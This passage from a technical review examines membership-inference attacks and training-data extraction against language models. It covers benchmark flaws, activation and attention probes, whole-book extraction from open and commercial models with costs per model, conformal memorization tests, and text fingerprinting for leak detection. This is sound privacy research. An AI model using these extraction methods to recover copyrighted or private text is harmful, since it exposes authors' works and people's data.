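The differences between members and non-members can be very small. For one collection of scientific papers, Das and colleagues called a paper a member if everything it cited was from before 2022. This rule identified 10.6 percent of members with no false positives. In another collection, the two groups were papers from February 2023 and papers from March 2023, chosen to keep the dates as close as possible. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March, and a conference deadline fell in the same month. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or the name of that conference's template.

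These results show that a high score on these collections is not evidence of membership leakage, because differences in date and wording could produce the same score. For example, an older news item may get a higher log-probability only because the training data contains more text from its period. The attacks may still detect membership. A word-count classifier can be used to check a benchmark for such differences. Its AUC should be about 0.5, and the benchmark fails if it is much higher. Rupa and Andy's second set of controls served the same purpose for probes.

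Using a developer's own held-out data doesn't always solve the problem. MIMIR, a popular benchmark, compares the training data of the Pythia models with held-out text from the same dataset, the Pile. Its makers removed held-out texts that overlapped too much with the training data, so that no non-member was a near-copy of a member. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) explains that this filtering removes repetitive and widely copied texts from the non-members but leaves them among the members. On some versions of MIMIR, a classifier that uses only word counts separates members from non-members with an AUC of 0.86.

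### Tests with matched texts

Wang and colleagues found a simpler way to get matched texts. Developers shuffle their data before training, so the batches used just before a given point in training contain the same kind of text as those used just after. If an open model has saved intermediate versions, researchers can take the one from that point and treat the earlier batches as members and the later ones as non-members.

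They did this for Pythia at step 97,000, near the end of its first pass through the data. Four blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, so the benchmark passed the check. The researchers then tested six attacks, including average log-probability, Zlib and Min-K%, on five Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly above chance. On OLMo 7B, the best attack reached 0.521, which is also within the range expected by chance.

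With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the test could miss a very weak signal, with an AUC of perhaps 0.52. Attacks may also work on particular kinds of text, such as code. But the main finding is not surprising, because a randomly chosen training passage is one of many millions and the model has usually seen it only once. Huang and colleagues found that a single exposure leaves little trace.

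The attacks do better on some other training data. In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models, whose developers published the data from every stage of training. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary, length and, where they could, date and quality. They also searched the entire training data for each non-member's 13-token sequences and kept the non-member only if fewer than 20 percent of them appeared. Across nine kinds of text, the word-count classifier averaged an AUC of 0.50.

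Zlib and one of the three attacks trained on labeled examples had the best average AUC, 0.68. Zlib's results varied widely by training stage. It averaged only 0.59 for the first and largest stage, which is mostly web pages, papers and code. It averaged 0.78 for the middle stage, where developers add selected, high-quality material, and 0.67 for the last, where they train the model to follow instructions. Shi and colleagues attribute these differences to the type of data rather than the stage, because curated math problems were much easier to detect than anything else. Zlib's average rose from 0.63 for the smallest model to 0.72 for the largest, but most of the gain came before 13 billion parameters.

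They also built a version of the benchmark with deliberately mismatched members and non-members. This changed the AUC of some attacks by as much as 0.42, more than twice the gap between the best average score and chance. An operator who sets a threshold on one kind of text and applies it to another could therefore get almost any result. The attacks that needed labeled examples also did worse when the researchers trained them on one kind of text and tested them on another.

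These tests leave open whether the attacks fail because they are weak or because there is little to find. To test this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA at a scale nobody had tried on language models. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and usually used 128 of them as references for each attack. Because they chose the training texts at random from a single collection, members and non-members did not differ systematically.

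LiRA clearly beat guessing, but not by much. For models that saw each text once and trained on a typical amount of data for their size, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2 percent, so more computing power would not help much. Training one model on its data ten times instead of once raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. This supports Mireshghallah and Li's view that fine-tuning, which usually repeats its data, is the riskier kind of training.

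The attack's predictions for individual texts were also unstable. Hayes and colleagues found that repeating the training with the data in a different order could change a text from a predicted member to a predicted non-member. Longer texts and texts that the model saw late in training were easier to identify. A password may be harder to identify because it is short, and its owner can't control when the model sees it.

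### Attacks that read activations and attention

*Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (2025) reads individual neurons instead of surface features because output probabilities might discard useful information that the model's internal states retain. This is reasonable, but a detector with thousands of inputs can also learn more about the text itself. Activations represent a text's meaning, including its topic and period, so a probe trained on WikiMIA could sort texts by those features, much as a word-count classifier would, instead of detecting membership.

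Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, largely avoided this problem. They collected texts that their target model had never seen, labeled a random half of them as members, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on that half. They then trained a linear probe to separate the two halves using the copy's activations, and applied it to the original model. Because they assigned the labels at random, the probe could not rely on members being older than non-members.

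The probe's AUC on WikiMIA was 0.698 for Pythia 2.8B, compared with 0.655 for the best output-based method Liu and colleagues tested. WikiMIA fails the word-count check, so this modest gain is uncertain. Their other main benchmark, ArxivMIA, also has members that are older than its non-members, and the probe's AUC there was about 0.6 at most. They came closest to a clean test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose makers had deliberately added exam questions to its training data. The non-members were other questions from the same exams. The probe's AUC was 0.540 for questions added once and 0.519 for questions added twice, while the output-based methods scored between 0.461 and 0.530.

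In *LUMIA*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024) trained their probes directly on each benchmark's labels, without the fine-tuned copy. They averaged each layer's activations over all the tokens in a text, trained a small classifier on each layer's averages and reported the AUC of the best layer. On WikiMIA, that AUC was 0.99, far above Liu and colleagues' 0.698. But a blind classifier had an AUC of 0.987 on the same benchmark, so nearly all of the improvement may have come from the probe learning about dates and topics.

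Their results on MIMIR give a better idea of how much the choice of non-members matters. The benchmark has several versions, depending on how much overlap with the training data its makers allowed. In the loosest version, they removed a non-member only if more than 80 percent of its 13-word sequences appeared in the training data. In the strictest, they removed it if more than 20 percent of its 7-word sequences did. These are the AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia:

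| Kind of text | Loose filter, log-probability | Loose filter, LUMIA | Strict filter, log-probability | Strict filter, LUMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | 0.506 | 0.580 | 0.780 | 0.980 |
| Math exercises | 0.485 | 0.600 | 0.921 | 0.950 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.600 | 0.574 | 0.660 |
| Code | 0.678 | 0.770 | 0.878 | 0.930 |

The model and its training data are the same in every column, so stronger memorization can't explain the jump from 0.580 to 0.980 for medical papers. Part of the jump may be legitimate, because a non-member that overlaps heavily with the training data is partly a member, and removing it makes the labels more accurate. But strict filtering also leaves an unusual set of non-members that a classifier can recognize by their wording. The loose filter gives more believable numbers, and under it LUMIA beats log-probability by about 0.05 to 0.12. Crediting that advantage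 to reading activations would require showing that a word-count classifier trained on the same labels doesn't have it too.

*AttenMIA*, by Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), uses attention weights instead. For each attention head, they measure how much the weights change from one layer to the next. In a second version, they measure how the weights change when they drop tokens from the input, replace tokens or add unrelated text in front. A small neural network, trained on the benchmark's labels, uses these measurements to predict whether the text was in the model's training data.

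On WikiMIA's 32-token texts, the version with changed inputs had an AUC of 0.996 for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. It caught 87.9 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, while the best output-based attack caught 13.3 percent. On MIMIR, its average AUC for Pythia 6.9B was 0.87, compared with 0.70 for perplexity. It is unclear whether the attack is good enough for serious use, as these scores suggest, because WikiMIA and some versions of MIMIR fail the word-count check, and Zaree and colleagues compare their attack with other attacks on the model rather than with a blind classifier.

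Two details make it more likely that a difference in wording explains the attack's success. The attack scored 0.99 on code for Pythia models trained on data with the duplicates removed, almost the same as for the ordinary models. Zaree and colleagues conclude that removing duplicates is a poor defense, but repetition is one of the main causes of memorization, so a signal that barely changes when duplicates are removed may not come from memorization. They also predict in one place that changing the input disturbs the attention more for members, and in another that it disturbs the attention less. A trained classifier can exploit a difference in either direction, so it would score well even if the reasoning behind both predictions were wrong.

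The highest scores come from Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*. Their attack briefly makes the model worse at the text under test. For a question *x* and answer *y*, they compute the gradient of the loss and take one small step in the direction that raises it, where *θ* stands for the model's weights and *η* for the size of the step:

*θ*′ = *θ* + *η* × gradient of loss(*x*, *y*)

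The method records three values before and after the step: the loss, the raw score of the correct token, and the dot product of the last layer's activation vector **h** with a fixed random vector **v**. It also measures how far **h** moved. A simple classifier combines these seven measurements. Across three models and three sets of questions, its AUC ranged from 0.8997 to 0.9998, and it beat the best competing method in eight of the nine combinations.

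The test was unusually easy. Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the member questions so that it would memorize them. For non-members, they used facts from after the model's training or questions paired with wrong answers. A model trained on basic geography will give "Paris" a higher probability than "Lyon" as the capital of France, even if it never trained on that exact question. The attack could therefore succeed by separating true statements from false ones. Ranjan and colleagues say that their members and non-members come from the same distribution, but they don't report a word-count check. Neither the later facts nor the wrong answers are a matched control.

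Most of the signal was already present in the model before the gradient step. Without any of the measurements taken after the step, the AUC on the WikiMIA questions for the smallest model fell only from 0.960 to 0.950. The step would be impractical in a live service, since the operator would have to change the model and restore it for every text.

All four studies came out before CheckMIABench and OLMo-Detect, and neither benchmark includes an attack that reads activations or attention, so no such attack has passed a test on a benchmark known to be clean. Wang and colleagues tested methods that measure the loss, and Shi and colleagues assumed that the attacker can see only output statistics. The missing experiment would need few resources because the models and the matched texts are public. For now, the best evidence is small gains, such as Liu and colleagues' on the planted exam questions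 and Dai and colleagues' on their two harder collections.

### Activations and the order of training

Activations can hold some information about what a model was trained on and when. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, showed this in an experiment that almost entirely rules out differences in wording as an explanation. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string such as "sjdhf". They then randomly divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on one group after another.

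They then asked the model a new kind of question about each string and recorded its activations. The average activations for the six groups lay roughly along a straight line in the order of training. A linear probe could tell the first group from the last with more than 90 percent accuracy, even for strings the probe had not trained on. The same kind of probe scored 50 percent on the original model, before fine-tuning, and also when the researchers mixed all six groups together from the start. The signal must therefore have come from the training rather than from the strings themselves.

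To test whether the probe was only detecting the model's confidence, the researchers balanced the groups for loss and confidence, and the signal remained. The study is therefore the clearest evidence so far that activations contain information about training that a simple output score misses. The effect also appeared in Qwen models and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. After 30 more passes through all the data in mixed order, the probe could still tell the first group from the last with about 63 percent accuracy.

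Rupa and Andy's probe, by contrast, failed to detect secrets they had planted by fine-tuning. They used a handful of secrets and a tiny model, while Krasheninnikov and colleagues had more than 4,000 strings for each probe and a much larger model, which may explain the difference. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer records could plausibly train a probe on thousands of its own records. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model saw each string about 20 times, and an error rate near 10 percent is far too high for an alarm. A customer who typed in her own account number could also set off the probe.

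### Membership is not reproduction

A text can be a member of a model's training data even though the model will almost never write it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA most strongly predicted to be members of one model's training data, and 713 of them were. They then computed how likely the model was to correctly continue each text from its beginning. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90 percent chance of extracting even the easiest member. They found no correlation between how easily LiRA identified a text and how easily an attacker could extract it.

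This is possible because LiRA measures whether training changed the model's loss on a text, not whether the text became likely. A passage can become far more likely and still be practically impossible to extract, as with much of *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B. A perfect membership test run on a company's files would show which were in the training data but not which the model might leak.

A monitor would instead run the test on what the model writes. A long passage of output that also appears in the training data is very probably copied, so membership is much more informative there. But a developer with the training data can search it directly, as Shi and colleagues did to filter their non-members, instead of inferring membership from activations. Inference is mainly useful to someone who has downloaded an open model without its training data. Even a perfect test would flag harmless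 software licenses that were in the training data and miss secrets that appear only in the prompt.

Zaree and colleagues tested their attack on generated text. They gave GPT-2 the openings of 14,000 web texts, had it continue them, then compared their membership score with how closely each continuation matched the original. The correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.32 for the best output-based score. They calculated the correlation from only the 1,000 closest matches and the 1,000 most distant ones, which makes it look stronger than it would across all the continuations. One of the two successful examples they print is an alphabetical list of countries, which the model could have continued without having seen that web page.

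## Extraction tests and how to tell recall from predictable text

An extraction test gets the model to produce the text itself, whereas a membership test can at best show that training on the text changed the model. If a model correctly continues the opening of a novel for several hundred words, it must have stored them in some form, because a match that long cannot come from chance or good guessing. This is the strongest evidence available from outputs alone, so researchers who study activations often use extraction tests to label which passages are memorized. Stoehr and colleagues, for example, counted a passage as memorized if GPT-Neo reproduced its next 50 tokens.

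Any mistake in the extraction test becomes a mistake in the labels. The most common mistake is to count text as recalled when the model could have predicted it without having seen it.

### The standard test and its probabilistic version

The usual procedure, called discoverable extraction, starts with 100 tokens from a training document. The tester gives the model the first 50, has it always choose its most probable next token, and checks whether it reproduces the other 50 exactly. Chatbots normally choose tokens with some randomness, so a passage that fails the test may still appear occasionally.

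Probabilistic extraction instead measures the probability *p* that the model writes the exact continuation. This doesn't require thousands of sample answers, because a single pass over the passage gives the probability of every token, and *p* is their product. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90 percent, *p* is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. The chance of getting at least one exact copy in *n* attempts is

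P(at least one copy) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attacker needs about 3/*p* attempts to be 95 percent sure of getting at least one copy, where *p* is the probability that a single attempt reproduces the passage. In this example, that is nearly 600 attempts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a passage as extracted if *p* is at least 0.1 percent. For a 50-token passage, this requires a typical probability of about 87 percent per token.

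The first extraction study of a large language model, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, called a text extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most probable output. Under this definition almost any sentence could count, because a model will repeat it on request, so the researchers kept their prompts short. They also filtered out predictable text with a smaller model or a Zlib score. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered training text from ChatGPT. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest exact match in that work was slightly over 4,000 characters. Since 2023, researchers have recovered whole books.

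### Books from open and commercial models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 overlapping tests for *The Great Gatsby*. Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which an average over all 200 books would have hidden. When given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the entire book.

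Ahmed and colleagues tried something similar on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that came in the right order. These are their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
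| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced at least 94 percent of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the other runs recovered 10 percent of a book or less, even though the researchers had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized. As a control, they tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models had been trained, and none could continue its opening.

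These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed and each figure comes from a single run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0 percent, or about 3,200 words, is weak evidence of how much it had memorized.

Ahmed and colleagues recovered none of *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, but the model's continuation used the book's characters and plot in different words. A probe that responds to stored knowledge of a book might flag this continuation, even though it contained no copied passage long enough to count as extraction.

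Courts have begun to consider this kind of evidence. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music-rights society, against OpenAI. Ahmed and colleagues summarize the ruling as holding that both a model's outputs and the text memorized in its weights can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal when they wrote in January 2026. In two American cases, judges found that training can be fair use, within limits, and noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their works. Better extraction results could therefore change the outcome of later cases. Cooper reports that current and prospective plaintiffs have asked about one recent study because they want to cite it, though Cooper thinks its main result is invalid.

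### Matches that prove too little

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned three leading models and reported that they could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a book. The models generated 100 versions of each excerpt from a detailed plot summary, and the study counted every run of five or more words that matched anywhere in the book. A book with 300 excerpts would therefore produce 30,000 outputs, or about 100 times as much text as the book contains. Cooper uses an invented sentence to show how this method can count ordinary phrases as recall. The words "two cups on the table" are counted as a match, though anyone might write them.

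The summaries also contained many of the book's names, events and phrases. The researchers discounted any five-word run that appeared in the summary, but a model could still assemble a matching phrase from words scattered through the summary. Cooper's objections are sound, though they don't show how much of the 85 to 90 percent is spurious. The study found continuous matches of hundreds of words, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction. Running the procedure on a book too new to be in the training data would have shown how much of the remaining matched text was coincidence.

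A complete sentence can also be weak evidence if the tester can search for a prompt that produces it. One method from 2024 searches for a string of odd characters and words that makes the model output a target sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the string is shorter. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues tried a slightly relaxed version on Llama 2 13B. It worked both for "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", a line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and for a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The prompt for Brunson's remark included several of its words.

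### A threshold from text the model never saw

Running the same test on text that the model cannot have memorized exposes all of these errors. When Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat short passages, it exactly repeated 70.1 percent of those from its training data and 70.6 percent of those from outside it. Someone who tested only the training passages might have reported a 70 percent extraction rate.

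Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal procedure, which statisticians call a conformal test. The tester first fixes the model, the kind of prompt and the score, which could be the probability of the exact continuation. The tester then collects *N* matched controls, selected in the same way as the texts under test. Each text under test gets a *p*-value:

*p*-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

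If the *p*-value is no higher than a false-positive rate chosen in advance, the tester calls the text memorized. This works because an unseen text that resembles the controls is equally likely to take any rank among the *N* + 1 texts. Its chance of ranking in the top *K* is therefore *K*/(*N* + 1), whatever the distribution of the scores.

With 99 controls, even a text that scores higher than all of them has a *p*-value of 1/100, so the test can't guarantee a false-positive rate below 1 percent. The lowest rate that *N* controls can guarantee is 1/(*N* + 1), so a rate of one in 10,000 requires 9,999 controls. Cooper and colleagues used 5,000 controls for a target of 0.1 percent. Since 0.001 × 5,001 is just over 5, their threshold is the fifth-highest control score, which a text has to exceed.

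The certified rate is an average over all the sets of controls the tester could have drawn, and an unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low. In the example with 5,000 controls, the true false-positive rate is between 0.03 and 0.2 percent for 95 percent of possible sets. The uncertainty is greater when the threshold depends on a single control. With 9,999 controls and a certified rate of one in 10,000, the true rate would be more than twice the certified rate for about one set in seven. A tester who needs to rely on that rate would need several times as many controls.

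The guarantee also applies to only one text at a time. A tester who checks 5,000 unseen texts with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent should expect about five false positives. Limiting the chance of any false positive across all 5,000 to 0.1 percent would take about five million controls.

LiRA addresses the same question by comparing models that trained on a text with models that didn't. The conformal test compares texts using a single model, so it requires no further training, but its reliability depends on how closely the controls match the texts being tested.

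### Results for Wikipedia and for books

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Each prompt was 50 tokens long, and the model had to continue it for either 10 or 50 tokens:

| | 10-token endings | 50-token endings |
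|---|---|---|
| Training passages completed exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| Certified false-positive rate, from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that threshold, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The model completes unseen 10-token endings about 24 percent as often as those from its training data. A study that tested only training passages would therefore wrongly attribute about a quarter of its hits to memorization. Short endings are also so easy to guess that one counts as memorized only if the model gives it a probability of at least 95 percent. For a 50-token ending, a probability of about one in 110,000 is enough, and the test finds more memorization even though the model completes far fewer passages.

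Only one control passed the 50-token test, and it contained older text that was probably in the training data. Cooper and colleagues found 12 such contaminated controls in all. Removing them raised the measured memorization rate at the strictest setting from 0.44 to 3.06 percent, because a contaminated control with a high score raises the threshold for every other text.

Contamination makes the test too strict, but badly matched controls can make it too lenient. All the Wikipedia controls are newer than the passages under test, the flaw that undermined WikiMIA. If entries about recent events are harder to predict, the controls will score too low, making the threshold too low. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the true false-positive rate could then exceed the certified one. A word-count classifier like the one Das and colleagues used would help show how serious the problem is.

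In their paired-book comparison, Cooper and colleagues first remove passages in which the newer book quotes older text. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". They then set the threshold at the highest remaining score in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten. This version of the test has no certified false-positive rate, because overlapping windows from one book are not a random sample.

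For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds for 50-token passages range from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, which correspond to a typical probability of 29 to 38 percent per token. Once quotations were removed, no 50-token passage in the control books had a probability above its book's threshold. By this standard, the model has memorized 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Making the thresholds 100,000 times higher lowers these figures only to 46.4 and 28.4 percent, so most of the text counted as memorized is well above the thresholds.

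As with *The Da Vinci Code*, the model will never produce much of this text in practice. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a text extractable only if it passes the test and the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts, such as 100,000. Counting near-copies raises the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that qualifies from 12.3 to 18.7 percent.

Besides random sampling, researchers can extract text from a model with a search that follows many likely continuations at once. The search takes about as much computation as 20 random attempts. It recovered passages, covering 1.8 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, that 100,000 random attempts would probably have missed. But it requires more control over the model than users of a commercial chatbot usually have.

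### Completing text absent from the training data

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) seem to challenge extraction tests in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and tested them on the first 50 tokens of every training document. When given the first 25 tokens, their 1.6-billion-parameter model wrote the other 25 exactly for 151,598 of these openings. They then deleted every exact copy of such openings from the data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed up to about 40 percent of them.

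Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random selection of these texts and found near-copies of every one, which had not been deleted because they differed slightly. When they also deleted every stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the openings, the share fell to about 1 percent. More of the remaining completions followed a simple pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no sign that a model had independently produced a distinctive passage. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) used the same 25-token test on OLMo 2 1B and found many completions, especially of licenses and other boilerplate, which tend to circulate in slightly different versions.

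In a second, more surprising experiment, Liu and colleagues took texts too recent for the models to have seen, including a news article and a social media post, and created up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one version, they replaced every second token with a random one, so no two neighboring tokens of the original remained. After fine-tuning on the damaged copies of the post, even a model with 500 million parameters could complete the original word for word.

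Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-copy of a training text counts as part of the training data, so a model that completes it is recalling the text, not guessing. This argument is convincing for the 40 percent, and Liu and colleagues' search supports it. It applies less well to the damaged copies, because a text with half its tokens replaced differs from the original by far more than the five tokens Cooper and colleagues allow in their near-verbatim book tests. Even so, the model had plainly learned the post from its training data.

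The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues mainly criticize defining membership by shared runs of tokens, and they too found that completion usually goes with membership. Together, the papers show that a long, calibrated match is good evidence that the model trained on the text or close variants of it, but not that it trained on a particular copy. An author who objects to the use of one copy may therefore need more proof. The difference hardly matters for a leak monitor, because a medical record is just as private whichever copy the model learned it from. But a model may still be able to recite a confidential document that a developer has deleted from the training data, since edited versions may remain.

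Small changes to the prompt can also help separate recall from skill, since recall should fail more abruptly. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) altered the prompts of 19 coding benchmarks and measured how sharply the answers of eight models got worse. StarCoder's sensitivity scores were as high as 0.8 on some benchmarks, including APPS, which its developers had used in training. But Djiré and colleagues note that a model may fail on an altered prompt because it never learned to solve that kind of problem. The method also needs several extra answers for every prompt, which would take a lot of computation in a live service.

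### What the labels teach a probe

If a researcher labeled a passage as memorized whenever OLMo 2 32B completed its last ten tokens, many of those completions would be ordinary predictions. A probe could then score well by detecting predictable text instead of recall. Some of the probe studies are open to this problem. Slonski's automatic labels accepted runs as short as ten tokens, and He and colleagues selected contaminated math problems by whether the model gave the exact answer, which a capable model can also work out.

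Labels from 50-token endings are much cleaner, but they make the probe's task too easy. Passages that the model completes correctly for 50 tokens are far more predictable than almost any control, so log-probability also separates the two groups. To show that activations add information beyond log-probability, researchers need memorized and unmemorized passages that look alike in the output.

Going by the percentages in Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the model completed the 10-token endings of 377 training passages and 91 unseen controls, and every token in both groups was the one it rated most probable. If a probe could distinguish these groups without relying on the dates of the entries, it would be detecting something that the output doesn't reveal. The tokens' probabilities may still differ between the groups, so researchers would have to match those too. Dentan and colleagues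 came closest to this comparison when they divided passages into guessed and recalled, but they sorted the passages by their patterns and didn't use unseen text. Measuring a low false-positive rate would require several thousand controls that the model completes, and finding those would mean testing a few hundred thousand unseen passages.

The thresholds from extraction tests would not work as alarms in a monitor, because they apply to a known text that someone else wrote, whereas a monitor checks what the model has just written. A model mostly writes tokens that it gives high probabilities, so many ordinary answers would exceed a typical probability of 38 percent per token.

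An operator could still use the conformal method with a probe's score by collecting *N* harmless answers from the same model and setting the threshold from their scores. The lowest false-positive rate the operator could certify would again be 1/(*N* + 1). The hard part would be making sure the answers are harmless, because a single recited passage among them could raise the threshold enough for the monitor to miss real leaks.

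## Text matching in data-loss prevention and in model output filters

Companies have long used data-loss prevention software to scan outgoing emails, uploads and files for confidential data, mostly by comparing them with text the company has registered as confidential. Similar methods now check the output of some language models. A detector that reads a model's activations has to improve on these methods. That is hard for word-for-word copies of a registered document, because matching finds nearly all of them and makes few mistakes. Matching does much worse on reworded text, and it can't find text that nobody has registered.

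### Patterns, hashed records and fingerprints

The simplest method searches for a pattern, such as a payment card number. Most card numbers have 16 digits, and the last one is a check digit. The check doubles every second digit starting with the first, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The total for a valid number is a multiple of 10. For 4485 3647 3952 7352, a sample number in Microsoft's documentation, the doubled digits give 42 and the others 38, for a total of 80. Only one random number in ten passes, so the check rules out most order numbers and tracking codes that happen to have 16 digits. But it can't distinguish a customer's card number from a sample number in a manual.

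*File Detection on Network Traffic Using Approximate Matching* (Breitinger and Baggili, 2014) explains that exact matching solves that problem by looking only for particular numbers. The company builds a table of hashes, one for each card number in its customer database. A hash is a short number that is always the same for the same text and almost always different for different texts. The scanner then hashes each number in an outgoing message and looks for the result in the table. It doesn't need the original numbers, though hashing protects short ones poorly. There are only a billion possible nine-digit social security numbers, so a thief with the table could hash them all unless the company had mixed a secret key into the hashes.

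Neither method suits contracts or design documents, because they have no fixed format and an employee may copy only part of one. A hash of the whole file detects exact copies, but changing one character changes the hash. Fingerprinting avoids this by hashing many short, overlapping pieces of the document and storing some of the hashes. If someone deletes a paragraph, the fingerprints of the other paragraphs still match.

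### Winnowing

The difficulty is choosing which hashes to store. Storing all of them would make the index much larger than the documents. Storing every tenth one fails if someone adds a character at the beginning, because every later piece shifts by one. Storing only hashes divisible by some number, such as 50, survives the shift but can leave long gaps. In a test on 500,000 web pages, *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) found a stretch of more than 29,900 characters with no such hash.

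Their own algorithm, winnowing, limits the size of the gaps:

1. Remove differences that shouldn't matter, such as spaces, punctuation and capital letters.
2. Hash every run of *k* characters.
3. Move a window across the hashes, *w* at a time, and keep the smallest hash in each window. In a tie, keep the one furthest to the right.
4. Store the hashes that remain, with their positions, as the document's fingerprints.

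Schleimer and colleagues illustrate this with a line from a pop song, "A do run run run, a do run run", using *k* = 5 and *w* = 4. The first step leaves "adorunrunrunadorunrun", which contains seventeen runs of five characters. Suppose the first twelve have these hashes:

adoru 77, dorun 74, orunr 42, runru 17, unrun 98, nrunr 50, runru 17, unrun 98, nruna 8, runad 88, unado 67, nador 39

The last five runs are the same as the first five, so they have the same hashes. In the first window (77, 74, 42, 17), the algorithm keeps the smallest hash, 17. The same 17 is the smallest in the next two windows, so they add nothing. The fourth window (17, 98, 50, 17) has two 17s tied for smallest, so the algorithm also keeps the one on the right. In total, it keeps 17, 17, 8, 39 and 17, five of the seventeen hashes.

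Now suppose someone writes "Ten run a dormitory". Without spaces, this shares the eight characters "nrunador" with the song. Those eight characters contain four runs of five, whose hashes are 8, 88, 67 and 39, exactly enough to fill a window. Both texts contain that window, so the algorithm keeps the 8 in both, and a search finds the match. In general, a shared passage of *w* + *k* − 1 characters contains *w* runs of *k* characters and always fills a window:

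shortest passage certain to be detected = *w* + *k* − 1

The match with the dormitory is also a coincidence, which is why real systems use a larger *k*. For the web pages, Schleimer and colleagues used *k* = 50 and *w* = 100, which detects every shared passage of at least 149 characters and ignores any shorter than 50. Winnowing kept 1.99 percent of the hashes, close to the 1.98 percent, or 2/(*w* + 1), that they had predicted for random text. A twelve-character password is too short to detect with these settings, so a company would have to protect it by exact matching.

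One of the three researchers has run MOSS, a service that looks for plagiarism in programming assignments, since 1997. They report that for each kind of document, some value of *k* yields mostly real copying, while a slightly smaller value produces many obvious false positives. They also say that no user has ever reported a false positive from MOSS, but here they count only hash collisions, in which two different passages have the same hash, and not matches between students who independently wrote the same lines.

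### Error rates in tests

In *Data Leak Detection as a Service*, Shu and Yao (2013) measured how often fingerprints catch leaks and how often they flag harmless traffic. They invented 20,000 financial records with names, social security numbers and card details, then uploaded them to a server on the internet. Their system hashes every run of eight characters in each packet, a small unit of network data, and scores the overlap with the protected records from 0 to 1. All 651 packets that contained records scored above 0.9.

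The harmless traffic consisted of half an hour of web browsing by each of 20 people and 517,424 emails from Enron, the energy company whose internal mail became public after its collapse. None of these packets or emails scored above 0.05, so any threshold between 0.05 and 0.9 would have separated the leaks perfectly. Since none of the emails would have raised a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate for similar mail is very probably below 6 in a million.

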